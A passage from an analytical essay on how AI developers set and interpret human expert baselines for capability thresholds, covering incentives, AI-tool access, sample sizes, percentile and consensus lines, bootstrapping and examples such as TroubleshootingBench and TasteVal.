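However, a bonus has to be large to influence a well-paid specialist. Suppose ten more minutes on a question would raise an expert's chance of getting it right from 40% to 60%. At $119 an hour, those ten minutes are worth about $20, so the bonus would have to be about $99 per correct answer for the 20-point gain to cover the extra time. On a test with 100 questions, an expert who got half of them right would receive almost $5,000 in bonuses. A bonus of one or two dollars would probably matter mostly as a signal that somebody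 will check the answers.

On multiple-choice tests, models normally answer every question, guessing if necessary, while a careful expert may leave some blank. With four options and one correct answer, an expert who leaves 20 of 100 questions blank gives up about five points that guessing would have earned. Even a small bonus for correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, can correct this unfairness by giving the expert a reason to guess, though telling experts to answer every question costs nothing.

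*STREAM (ChemBio)* describes the effect of incentives on baseline scores as potentially substantial but doesn't quantify it. A developer could measure the effect in its own group by offering the bonus to a random half of the experts, but typical baselines are too small for this. With 20 experts in each half and a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the halves' mean scores has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a true effect of five points would be hard to tell from chance.

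Offering each expert the bonus on a random half of the questions is better because it compares experts with themselves, so differences in ability between them don't affect the comparison. But experts may save their energy for the bonus questions, which would exaggerate the effect of the bonus. Cowley and colleagues suggest testing the pay in a pilot, along with the instructions.

### Internet, software and AI help

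If a model can search the web during the test, denying experts the same access unfairly lowers the human baseline. Web access also matches how scientists work, since hardly any of them solve a laboratory problem from memory alone. Searching is a problem when the answers are online. PaperBench let agents and humans use the internet but blocked the original researchers' code and other known replications. AwarenessBench allowed a calculator but no search engine, which makes sense for a test of a person's own reasoning.

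AI assistance matters more than any other tool, and benchmarks treat it in opposite ways. *ABC-Bench* baseliners could use AI only where the instructions explicitly allowed it, but they could always use other internet resources. Those working through the freelance marketplace Upwork had to turn on screen capture so that the organisers could check that they followed the AI rule. *AwarenessBench* also prohibited AI, but its participants answered on their own devices at times they chose.

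A few people who ignore a ban on AI tools can raise the expert baseline. Suppose ten experts would each score 35% without AI, but two secretly use a chatbot and score 55%. The group's average rises to 39%, and a model that scores 37% falls from above the baseline to below it. Experts can also break the ban by accident, because ordinary search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results.

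Other teams have let baseliners use AI. PaperBench participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and METR acknowledges that AI tools may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The AppSci-Bench agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it beat neither person. Because the people had a capable coding agent, these results don't show that the AI is behind an unaided expert.

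The case for allowing AI is that experts increasingly work with it. In the experiment on reproducing scientific results, people with an AI agent were about twice as fast as people without one, and the time limit probably hid part of the gain. Few professionals will give up a tool like that, so a baseline without AI describes a way of working that is disappearing, especially in programming. It may also be lower than what experts could do without AI in the past. A programmer who has delegated routine coding for two years is likely to be slower at writing everything by hand for a day than they were in 2021. The new baseline would then be lower than the 2021 baseline it is meant to reproduce, and a model would cross it too early.

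But allowing current AI makes the line move whenever a better model comes out. It can also make the line impossible to cross. If the experts may use the model under test, they can submit its answers unchanged and match it, and they beat it whenever they manage to correct a mistake. Suppose experts score 35% alone, the model scores 50%, and experts using the model score 55%. The model is 15 points above the unaided experts and 5 points below the experts who use it. Each of these lines answers a different question, and the threshold determines which one matters:

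| What the threshold is about | Appropriate baseline | Model scoring 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A novice gets advice that only an expert could give before | Experts without AI (35%) | Above the line |
| AI replaces a company's whole research staff | Staff working with the model (55%) | Below the line |

For a threshold about replacing staff, the five points that people still add are evidence that the model can't yet replace them. Those points are irrelevant to a threshold about novices, because a novice has the model but no expert to correct it.

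Thresholds that specify a year need a third arrangement. OpenAI's researchers already had chatbots in 2024, so a faithful baseline for its self-improvement threshold would give today's engineers the AI tools of that year. OpenAI could do this with its own older models if it has kept them working, but an outside evaluator could use only the old models that are still available.

A developer can also allow AI for one part of the work and prohibit it for another. TasteVal tests how well people and models plan experiments and interpret results. Its experts couldn't use AI for either, but the same AI coder wrote the programs for everyone. This keeps slow typing and forgotten syntax from lowering the experts' scores on a test of judgement. The approach works only when the skill being tested can be separated from the rest of the job. That would be much harder for laboratory troubleshooting, where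 noticing a problem and knowing its cause are closely connected.

If a threshold compares models with unaided experts, it helps to test those experts soon. Biologists and programmers who spent most of their careers without AI are still easy to find, and their scores on a private set of questions will remain usable for years if the questions don't leak. A developer that waits until a model is near the threshold may have to recruit people who have never done the work without AI.

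## How many experts are enough

Even after a developer has chosen its experts and fixed their conditions, the measured baseline can differ from the true one by chance, and the size of the group determines by how much. How many experts are enough depends on which number the developer takes from the scores. With twelve experts, a developer can estimate the average to within about eight points. But unless it makes assumptions about how ability is distributed, it can't put any upper limit on the 80th percentile, which is the number OpenAI takes from a group of twelve.

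In an invented group of the same size, twelve biologists score 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 29, 31, 34, 37, 44 and 53% on a troubleshooting test. Their average is 28.8%. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, is 12 points.

### Ability and luck in a single score

Those 12 points have two causes. Some biologists really are better at troubleshooting than others, and some had better luck with the questions. Statisticians separate the two by squaring the standard deviation, which gives the variance, because the variances of independent causes add up:

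observed variance = between-expert variance + noise variance

Between-expert variance measures how much true ability differs among experts. The noise variance of one person's score is p(1 − p)/m, where p is the chance that the person answers a question correctly and m is the number of questions. For an expert who gets about 30% right on a 20-question test, the noise variance is 0.3 × 0.7/20 = 0.0105, a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points.

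If true ability has a standard deviation of 8 points and this short test adds noise of 10.2 points, the scores will have a standard deviation of √(8² + 10.2²), or about 13 points. More than half of the variance in scores then comes from noise. With 156 questions, the noise falls to 3.7 points and the standard deviation of the scores to 8.8, close to the true 8.

A developer can estimate the true spread among experts from a short test by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance. The estimate is rough for a small group. With twelve experts and an observed standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 8.5 to 20 points.

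How many questions each expert should answer follows from the same formula. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, a study that compared software with radiologists on CT scans, used the standard version:

m = Z² × P(1 − P)/d²

Here P is the expected score, d is the margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The study used an expected accuracy of 0.81 and a margin of 0.10, so it needed 59 scans that showed disease. For an expert who scores around 30%, the same margin requires 81 questions, and a margin of 0.05 requires 323.

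### Uncertainty in the average

The standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the experts' scores and n is the number of experts. For the invented group it is 12/√12, or 3.5 points. To get a 95% interval, the developer multiplies the standard error by 1.96 if the group is large. A small group needs a bigger multiplier because s is itself an estimate, and for twelve people it is 2.20. The interval is 28.8% plus or minus 7.6 points, or roughly 21% to 36%.

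Rearranging the formula gives the number of experts needed for a chosen margin d: n = (1.96 × s/d)². With s = 12, a margin of three points takes about 62 experts, five times as many as the invented group has. Halving the margin quadruples the number of experts needed. The uncertainty in s also makes n uncertain. If the true standard deviation is 8.5 points, 31 experts are enough, but if it is 20, the developer needs more than 170. A developer that has tested twelve people and plans to test more should therefore recompute s as the scores come in.

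The formula slightly overstates the standard error when the reference population is very small. If only 300 specialists exist and a developer tests 50 of them, the standard error is multiplied by √(250/299), which reduces it by about 9%. Testing 12 of the 300 reduces it by only 2%.

So far the calculation covers only the choice of experts, but the questions are a sample too. The 156 questions on the test stand for the much larger set of problems that could arise in a laboratory, and another 156 would have been a little easier or harder. When every expert answers the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, so s/√n doesn't include this error.

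A fuller formula for the variance of the experts' average has three terms:

variance = A/n + Q/m + R/(n × m)

A is the between-expert variance, Q is how much the questions differ in difficulty, and R is what remains, mostly luck on single answers. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 8 points and question difficulty one of 20 points, with an average score of 30%. (In the formula, A is then 0.0064, Q is 0.04 and R is about 0.164.)

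| Experts | Questions | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 20 | 4.6 points |
| 12 | 156 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 156 | 1.8 points |

On the 20-question test, adding 88 experts reduces the standard error of the average by about one point, and no number of experts could bring it below 4.5 points. On the long test, the number of experts is the main limit on precision.

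Scores can shift when the test questions change. In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the model scored 41.4% on SecureBio's full Virology Capabilities Test and 46.0% on the part that needs no images. The o3 model scored 2.8 points higher on that part than on the full test. The expert score would presumably change too, but the card gives one only for the full test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the version released in July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, down from 322 in the earlier version. An expert average from the old version applies to the new one only after someone recomputes it on the questions that were kept.

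Giving the model the same questions as the experts removes part of this error, because a hard set lowers both scores. The questions may still happen to suit models better than people, or the reverse.

### Resampling both

For anything more complicated than an average, evaluators usually find the interval by bootstrapping. They draw twelve experts at random, with replacement, from the twelve they tested, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the expert line from this sample, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

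A sound bootstrap resamples both the experts and the questions each time, because resampling only one ignores the variation in the other and usually gives an interval that is too narrow. Related questions should be resampled as a group. A test with three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures effectively has between 52 and 156 independent questions, depending on how much the questions about each procedure have in common.

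*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) uses a bootstrap to separate these sources of uncertainty. Its benchmark, adapted from a detective board game, has 37 questions about eleven cases. Five people played it, and two of the models, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1, each played it five times. The table gives each model's estimated percentile among human players, with 95% intervals.

| What the bootstrap redraws | GPT-5 (98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (53rd percentile) |
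|---|---|---|
| Model runs only | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| Questions only | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| People only | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

Leelawat and Griffin conclude that people and questions contribute about equally to the uncertainty. That fits GPT-5, but for GPT-4.1 the people-only interval is more than twice as wide as the questions-only one. GPT-4.1 scored almost exactly the human average, where a small shift in a group of five experts changes the model's percentile by many points. Its full interval gives almost no information about where it stands relative to experts.

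The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty when the group is small. It resamples only the people in the group, so in the invented group no redrawn line can exceed 53%, the best score. The profession might well contain many people who would do better.

### The 80th percentile of twelve people

OpenAI sets the TroubleshootingBench threshold near the top of the expert group's scores. The procedures behind the questions are not available online, and question writers who adapted a published procedure had to change at least several steps. Other experts then reviewed the questions.

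The expert baseline, 36.4%, is the 80th percentile of the twelve baseliners' scores. OpenAI has used it since the GPT-5 card of August 2025, including in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because models may be close to its ceiling.

A randomly chosen expert has an 80% chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile of the profession, so the chance that all twelve experts do is 0.8¹², or 6.9%. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so even the highest of the twelve scores cannot serve as the upper end. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the interval has no upper end.

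The interval does have a lower end, which is the seventh-lowest score. The chance that six or fewer of the twelve experts score below the true 80th percentile is 1.9%, which is within the allowance, but the chance for seven or fewer is 7.3%, which is not. In the invented group, whose 80th percentile also comes to 36.4%, the interval is "29% or higher".

The smallest group that gives an upper end is the smallest n for which 0.8ⁿ is below 2.5%, which is 17. Its interval runs from the tenth-lowest score to the very highest. A median line is much less demanding, since six experts are enough for a two-sided interval. (Whether a developer should use the median, an upper percentile or a consensus of the group is a separate choice.)

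The Astra card describes two other tests with an 80th-percentile line. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 19 baseliners and a line of 54%. The virology test had 36, and the card takes its figures from SecureBio's paper, which reports a mean of 22.1% and a 78th percentile of 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the latter to 31% and treats it as the 80th percentile. (The GPT-5 card attributed the 22.1% to the "median domain expert", so the newer card at least clears up which statistic it is.)

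| Test | Experts | Line | Lower end of the 95% interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 7th-lowest score | none |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 54% | 12th-lowest score | highest score |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 | 31% | 24th-lowest score | 3rd-highest score |

A developer can get an upper limit for the 80th percentile from twelve people by assuming that ability follows a bell curve. The 80th percentile is then 0.84 standard deviations above the average. For the invented group that is 39%, with an interval of roughly 32% to 50%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption. Expertise in a narrow technique might be lopsided, with most biologists scoring low and a few who have run the procedure for years scoring very high, and twelve scores are too few to show whether it is.

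Even the 36.4% depends on the interpolation method. The 80th percentile of twelve scores falls between two people's scores, and software packages interpolate differently. For the invented scores, one Excel function gives 36.4% and another gives 39.8%. Losing one participant would also change the result. The first function would give 34% without the top scorer and 37% without the bottom scorer.

Estimating an upper percentile takes more experts than estimating an average to the same precision. If scores follow a bell curve and the developer reads the 80th percentile directly off the ranked scores, it needs about twice as many people. A three-point margin of error, which took 62 experts for an average, would take about 126.

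TasteVal is the extreme case, because Jaffe and Sherburn set the line for each task at the best of at least two expert attempts. If scores follow a bell curve and each task has about three experts, that line lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 80th percentile. With ten experts, it would lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A line defined as the best attempt therefore rises as the developer recruits more people, even if the profession hasn't changed, and it is stricter for tasks with more attempts.

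### Why short tests raise the line

More experts would not correct the other problem with upper percentiles, which is that luck inflates them, especially when the test is short. The people near the top are disproportionately the lucky ones, whereas in an average good and bad luck cancel out.

In the earlier example of a 20-question test, experts average 30%, with a true spread of 8 points and an observed spread of 13. The true 80th percentile is about 37% (30 + 0.84 × 8), but the observed one is about 41% (30 + 0.84 × 13). A model with a long-run score of 39% would be better than four-fifths of the profession but still fall below the threshold. Testing a thousand experts would make the 41% more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 37%. This error is dangerous because models cross the threshold later than they should.

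With 156 questions, the observed 80th percentile is only 7.4 points above the average, so there is little cause for concern about TroubleshootingBench's baseline if each baseliner answered every question. OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

The virology test is more exposed to chance, because its experts answered subsets of questions tailored to their specialities. If scores follow a bell curve, a mean of 22.1% and a 78th percentile of 30.8% imply an observed standard deviation of about 11 points. If each expert had answered only 20 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the 78th percentile of true ability would be nearer 27%. Astra's 55.8% is far above either figure, but several models from early 2025 scored much closer to the threshold, and a difference of four points could have mattered for them.

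 A model that scored 29% would be above one line and below the other.

### "Beats every expert"

Recent models have passed so many expert baselines that evaluators now often report that a model outscored every expert tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives this result for all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio described similar results for GPT-5.5 as the "100th percentile", which is correct for the people it tested but can't be literally true of a whole profession.

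What the result implies about the profession follows from the same reasoning as before. Let p be the share of the population that the model would beat. If the developer drew n experts at random, the chance that the model beats them all is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 5% and solving gives the lowest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Experts tested, all beaten | Share of the population beaten, at least |
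|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 36 | 92% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Beating all twelve baseliners therefore falls just short of showing that a model exceeds the 80th percentile. Beating fourteen out of fourteen would be enough. GPT-5 also beat all five people in the detective game, which on its own supports only the claim that it is better than 55% of players. Leelawat and Griffin's analysis gives a much higher lower limit, 86%, because it assumes that human scores follow a bell curve.

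The bound applies to the population from which the experts are a random sample. For a convenience sample, that population is people like those who agreed to take part, so the bound does not cover those who declined.

If a model beats eleven of twelve experts instead of all twelve, the bound drops from 78% to 66%, so it matters how an evaluator treats a single exception. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint did not outscore one World Class Biology expert, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio disclosed this in a caption but still reported the 100th percentile.

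If an expert answered only two questions and got both right, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from 16% to 100%. The checkpoint scored 53.2%, so the comparison can't show which of them is better. Counting the expert as unbeaten would be unfair to the checkpoint, but dropping them after seeing the result would let an evaluator exclude any inconvenient expert. Evaluators should avoid both problems by setting a minimum number of answered questions in advance and applying it equally to experts who did well and those who did badly.

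Luck in the experts' scores generally makes it harder to show that a model is better than every expert. The highest of many noisy scores is usually above that expert's true level, so a model that beats every score has typically beaten a threshold that was somewhat too high. Failing to beat every expert on a short test is weak evidence that the model isn't better than all of them.

### What radiology does about readers and cases

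Medical researchers have had the same two-sided sampling problem for decades. When a company tests whether a new imaging technique or piece of software helps doctors, the result depends on which doctors took part and which patients' scans they read. Researchers address this with the multi-reader multi-case study, in which several doctors (the readers) interpret scans from many patients (the cases), and the analysis treats both as samples. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the design as a US Food and Drug Administration requirement for evaluating imaging products before they reach the market. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes it as a common way to evaluate software that assists clinicians.

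Often the same doctors read the same patients' scans with both techniques, so only the technique differs. Each reader sees the scans in random order, with at least a month between two readings of the same case to reduce the chance of remembering it. The correct diagnosis comes from a source separate from the readers, which *G4 & the balanced metric family* notes is often a panel of independent expert clinicians. Question writers should likewise be separate from baseliners.

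The minimum number of readers advised for reader studies doesn't apply to expert baselines. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore with 500 cases and 17 radiologists, cites advice by Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to generalise to other readers and cases. But a reader study usually measures how much each doctor improves with a new technique, and comparing doctors with themselves removes the differences in ability between them. An expert baseline needs the average ability, or something harder to estimate, such as a percentile. If ability has a standard deviation of 8 points and improvement has a standard deviation of 3, four readers give a standard error of 4 points for the average ability but only 1.5 points for the improvement.

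The Singapore study's readers were four consultants, four senior residents and nine residents. It included more residents because they were expected to differ most from one another. A developer that tests both professors and recent graduates could likewise spend more of its budget on whichever group varies more, then weight the groups by their share of the reference population.

Radiology's split-plot design may be the most useful method to borrow for long tests. Researchers divide readers and cases into blocks, and each group of readers interprets only its own block, whereas in a fully crossed study every reader interprets every case. A developer could divide a 156-question test into four booklets of 39 questions and give each booklet to a different three of its twelve experts. With the variances assumed earlier, the standard error of the average would rise only from 3.0 to 3.4 points, and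 each expert would do a quarter of the work.

If each expert answers fewer questions, the saving can be used to test more experts. Forty-eight experts who answer 39 questions each give as many answers as twelve who answer all 156, but their average has a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.0. Busy specialists would probably also be easier to recruit for the shorter booklet. Each booklet should have a similar mix of topics and difficulty, or an expert's score will depend on which booklet they were given.

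This arrangement helps less when the line is set at the 80th percentile. On 39 questions, luck adds about 7 points of spread to each score, so the 80th percentile of the raw scores is 9 points above the average when the true one is 7 points above. Twelve experts are too few to estimate the upper end of the range and forty-eight are enough, but the developer has to subtract the variance due to luck before setting the line.

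## Turning expert scores into one line

When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared its models with two expert scores on the same test of practical laboratory knowledge. Every model beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). Whether the models had passed expert level therefore depended on which score was used as the baseline.

OpenAI wrote the multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous biological agents. Some questions cover tacit knowledge, which outsiders could get only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others concern failed procedures, and OpenAI expects only people who have tried those procedures to know the answers. The questions are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

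OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives a third line for this test, the median expert's score of 57%.

| Expert line | Score | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 57% | All models in the December 2024 card |
| 80th percentile | 63% | All models in the August 2025 card |
| Consensus | 80% | None in August 2025; GPT-5.5 Pro, with 81.67%, in April 2026 |

A developer that used the median as its threshold would have recorded a crossing by December 2024. If it had used the consensus, it would not have recorded one until after August 2025, at least eight months later. In April 2026, the standard GPT-5.5 still scored below the consensus when OpenAI excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, which equals 49 out of 60, so if the test has 60 questions, it passed the consensus by one question.

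The gap is smaller on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a test about errors in published procedures. The 19 PhD scientists had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%, and in August 2025 every model scored below both. In the April 2026 card, every model was still below the consensus, but the card omits the median, so it doesn't show whether any model had overtaken the typical scientist.

OpenAI gave the consensus figure as 57% in December 2024 and as 54% from August 2025. The GPT-6 Astra card then described the same 54% as an 80th percentile. That label is plausible, because if scores follow a bell curve with a median of 42%, an 80th percentile of 54% implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is ordinary for such a group. But the label changes what it means for a model to beat 54%, since a consensus is the experts' joint answer and a percentile ranks individual experts. OpenAI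 doesn't explain in any of these cards how it formed a consensus.

### The average, the median and the 80th percentile

The invented group of twelve biologists from earlier has an average score of 28.8%, a median of 28%, an 80th percentile of 36.4% and a best score of 53%. A model that scores 34% beats the average and the median but not the 80th percentile or the best score.

The average and the median are close here because the scores are fairly symmetrical. They differ more when a few specialists score far above everyone else. If nine experts score 20% and one scores 90%, the average is 27% and the median is 20%. A model that scores 25% does better than nine of the ten experts. But a novice who asked one of the ten at random would get a right answer 27% of the time, slightly more often than from the model. The median therefore shows whether the model is better than the typical expert, while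 the average shows how often a randomly chosen expert would be right.

OpenAI has used both the mean and the median without explaining why. For BioLP-Bench, a published test with a format similar to ProtocolQA's, the o1 card used the published average expert score of 38.4%, and o1-preview came closest with 36%. For ProtocolQA, the same card used the median and consensus expert scores. If a few very strong experts raised the BioLP-Bench average, the typical expert may have scored below 36%, which would mean o1-preview had already passed the typical expert.

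Setting the line at the 80th percentile tests whether the model is as good as the stronger members of the group. One argument for this is that a novice who could choose an adviser would look for a good one. Another is that baseliners often perform below their ability, and a higher percentile partly makes up for that. The argument against it is that a higher line lets a model go longer without safeguards, especially since luck already inflates upper percentiles on short tests. On the tacit-knowledge test, moving the line from the median to the 80th percentile raised it by six points, but every model still scored above it.

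A benchmark can also use a separate median for each task, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its interactive puzzle environments. Human testers showed that people could solve every environment, so the benchmark also compares how many actions a player needs. R&D World reports that, in a run at maximum effort with OpenAI's own context-management software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer on average. A typical player would beat the median on only about half the levels, so 96% is well past parity with that player, though OpenAI describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity". The best players might also beat the median on almost every level, so the 96% figure doesn't show how Astra compares with them.

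In OpenAI's old persuasion test, raters scored arguments from a Reddit forum, written by people or by models, from 1 to 5. OpenAI then calculated a number that looks like a percentile but is the probability that a randomly chosen model argument got a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI's models reached 80–90%, and the o1 card reserved "superhuman" for results above 95%.

Noisy ratings pull this number towards 50%. Suppose a model always writes at the true 95th percentile of human arguments, and random error in each rating is as large as the true spread among those arguments. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73 times that spread. The model is 1.645 spreads above the average, so it wins with a probability of only 83%. A model could be better than 95% of human writers and remain well below OpenAI's superhuman line. (Persuasion is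 no longer one of the areas the company's framework covers.)

### How a consensus beats its members

A developer can turn a group's answers into a consensus in at least three ways. It can count votes on each question, have the experts discuss the question and submit one answer, or ask a senior expert to choose between the answers. Of these, only the result of a vote can be calculated from the experts' individual answers.

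Suppose five experts answer 100 questions independently. Each expert has a 70% chance of being right on 75 of them and a 20% chance on the other 25. No two experts make the same mistake. The average expert scores 57.5%.

The majority score depends on the chance that at least three of the five experts are right. That chance is 84% on the easier questions and 6% on the harder ones, so the majority gets about 64 questions right. Voting helps on the easier questions because three experts are rarely wrong at once, but it hurts on the harder ones because most experts are wrong and outvote the one who is right.

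The group could also submit its most common answer, even if fewer than half gave it. Under this rule, two experts who agree on the right answer outvote three who each make a different mistake. Or the developer could give credit whenever at least one expert was right. The table shows how the same people score under each rule, and how the scores change with 19 of them.

| Rule | 5 experts | 19 experts |
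|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Majority answer | 64% | 73% |
| Most common answer | 79% | 98% |
| At least one expert right | 92% | 99.6% |

"Consensus" could describe either the second or the third row, and the two are 25 points apart with 19 experts. All the combined scores also rise with the size of the group, even when the individual experts are no better.

Real experts gain less than this because they learn from the same textbooks and share misconceptions, so they make the same mistakes. A multiple-choice test also has few wrong options, which makes experts who err more likely to choose the same one. If most questions are like the 25 harder ones, a group's vote could even score lower than its typical member. On an open-ended test, someone has to decide which answers are the same before counting them, and a strict judge will get different scores from a lenient one.

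Discussion, unlike voting, lets an expert persuade the others with an argument or notice a slip in someone's calculation. It can also do harm if the most senior person is wrong and nobody objects. The 2023 paper on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, gives an idea of how much slips can matter. It reports that experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives the expert baseline as 70%, close to the midpoint of the two scores.

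A model that scored 69% would have beaten the experts by the first figure and lost to them by the other two. The choice of figure mattered when *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models with experts and concluded that several matched or exceeded expert level on GPQA's biology questions. It no longer matters for GPQA as a whole, where scores rose from 39% for GPT-4 when the benchmark appeared to 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later.

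The 74% is closer to what a good adviser would deliver, because advisers can normally reread their work. But the 65% is the fairer comparison for a model that answers once and can't withdraw a mistake. A developer that wants to use the higher figure should let the model check its answers too.

Mistakes in the answer key also affect a consensus score. Justen found that scores on several other biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the data. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a panel that always agrees on the correct answer scores 95%, and a model that has learned the same errors as the question writers might score higher.

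### When one right answer is enough

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a contest one afternoon in 2025 in which teams of people attempted problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. The results gave two human baselines, the average team's score and a combined score that counted every problem solved by at least one team. An AI model scored above the average but below the combined score.

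The gap between two such lines depends on how much the teams' solved problems overlap. If four teams each solve 20% of the problems, their combined score is 20% when they all solve the same ones and 80% when no two teams solve the same one. A large gap means that the teams had different strengths and that a larger contest would have produced a higher combined score. The contest is no longer a useful baseline for current models, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems.

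A combined score assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer. In the invented group of five, at least one expert is right on 92 of the 100 questions, but a person who receives five different suggestions doesn't know which one to believe. The 92% fairly describes what the group can offer if trying a suggestion takes an hour and costs little, but the majority's 64% is a better estimate if each attempt takes two months.

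### The best of several attempts

The simplest upper line is the best score anyone achieved, which rises with the number of people tested.

With two experts, it takes only a short calculation to find out by how much. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, two random scores differ by 2σ/√π on average. The better of the two lies half that distance above the mean, which is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. For a group of n, the expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean, is

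∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of people who score below z. The formula multiplies the two because the best score is z only when one of the n people scores z and the other n − 1 score lower. With a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the line moves as follows.

| Experts tested | Expected best, above the mean | Line |
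|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 37% |
| 3 | 10 points | 40% |
| 5 | 14 points | 44% |
| 12 | 20 points | 50% |
| 24 | 23 points | 53% |
| 100 | 30 points | 60% |

A model that scores 42% would usually beat the best human if the developer tested two or three experts, but would usually lose if the developer tested five. Best-human lines are therefore comparable only if they come from groups of experts of about the same size.

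The o1 card contains a softer version of this line. OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare model answers with human answers to long questions about biological threats. The human answers came from the three highest-scoring responses by experts with internet access in an earlier study. Evaluators preferred o1's answer for accuracy 75% of the time, which OpenAI describes as outperforming "the expert baseline". How much more impressive it is to beat a top-three answer than a typical one depends on the number of experts in the earlier study, because the top three are the best 30% of ten people but the best 6% of fifty.

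### TasteVal's line

TasteVal, the October 2026 benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, bases its whole comparison on a best attempt. Its eight AI research tasks include choosing training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. An AI coder runs the proposed experiments. During this process, the person or model under test sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a hidden set.

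The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. The expert baseline for each of the eight tasks was the best of about three attempts, so the overall baseline represents an imaginary researcher who matches the strongest performer on every task.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure how efficiently a test-taker uses computing time. They take the weaker run's final score, find when the stronger run first reached it, and divide the weaker run's full budget by that time. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert had after 40, its multiplier is 2. Their second measure ignores computing time and compares final scores on a scale where a weak starting solution is 0 and the best expert is 1. Each model attempted each task six times, and its result is an average over those runs. The table gives some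 of the results, with 95% intervals for the first measure.

| Model | Computing multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |

Of these, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, as did Fable 5.1, but comparing everyone on the remaining seven barely changed its multiplier (2.25). Opus 4.8 reaches the line on final score, where it matched the best experts, but falls below it on efficiency because it made less efficient use of its computing.

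Like PaperBench, TasteVal compares a model's average run with the best human run, so Opus 5.5's result is stronger evidence that it is better than the typical expert in this group. Models just below the line could also be better than the typical expert. If the typical expert needs twice as much computing as the best of three to reach the same score, every multiplier would roughly double when measured against the typical expert, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would rise from 0.59 to about 1.2.

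The delay this causes depends on how fast models improve. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. A line twice as demanding delays the crossing by about three months at the current pace, and would have delayed it by more than a year at the old pace. Final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

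The intervals in the table don't account for variation among experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn's bootstrap redraws the tasks and the models' runs but keeps the experts' results fixed. They report large variance in human performance, and with about three people per task, another group could have produced a noticeably higher or lower line. Opus 5.5's interval therefore applies only to its comparison with the best of these particular attempts.

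The line also applies only under the conditions in which the experts set it. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which real researchers often lack, from two models, and the models' multipliers fell by about half. Opus 5.0's fell from 1.12 to 0.54. No expert attempted these harder versions, so the lower multipliers still compare the models with people who could see their scores. They don't show whether the models would do worse than experts under the same conditions.

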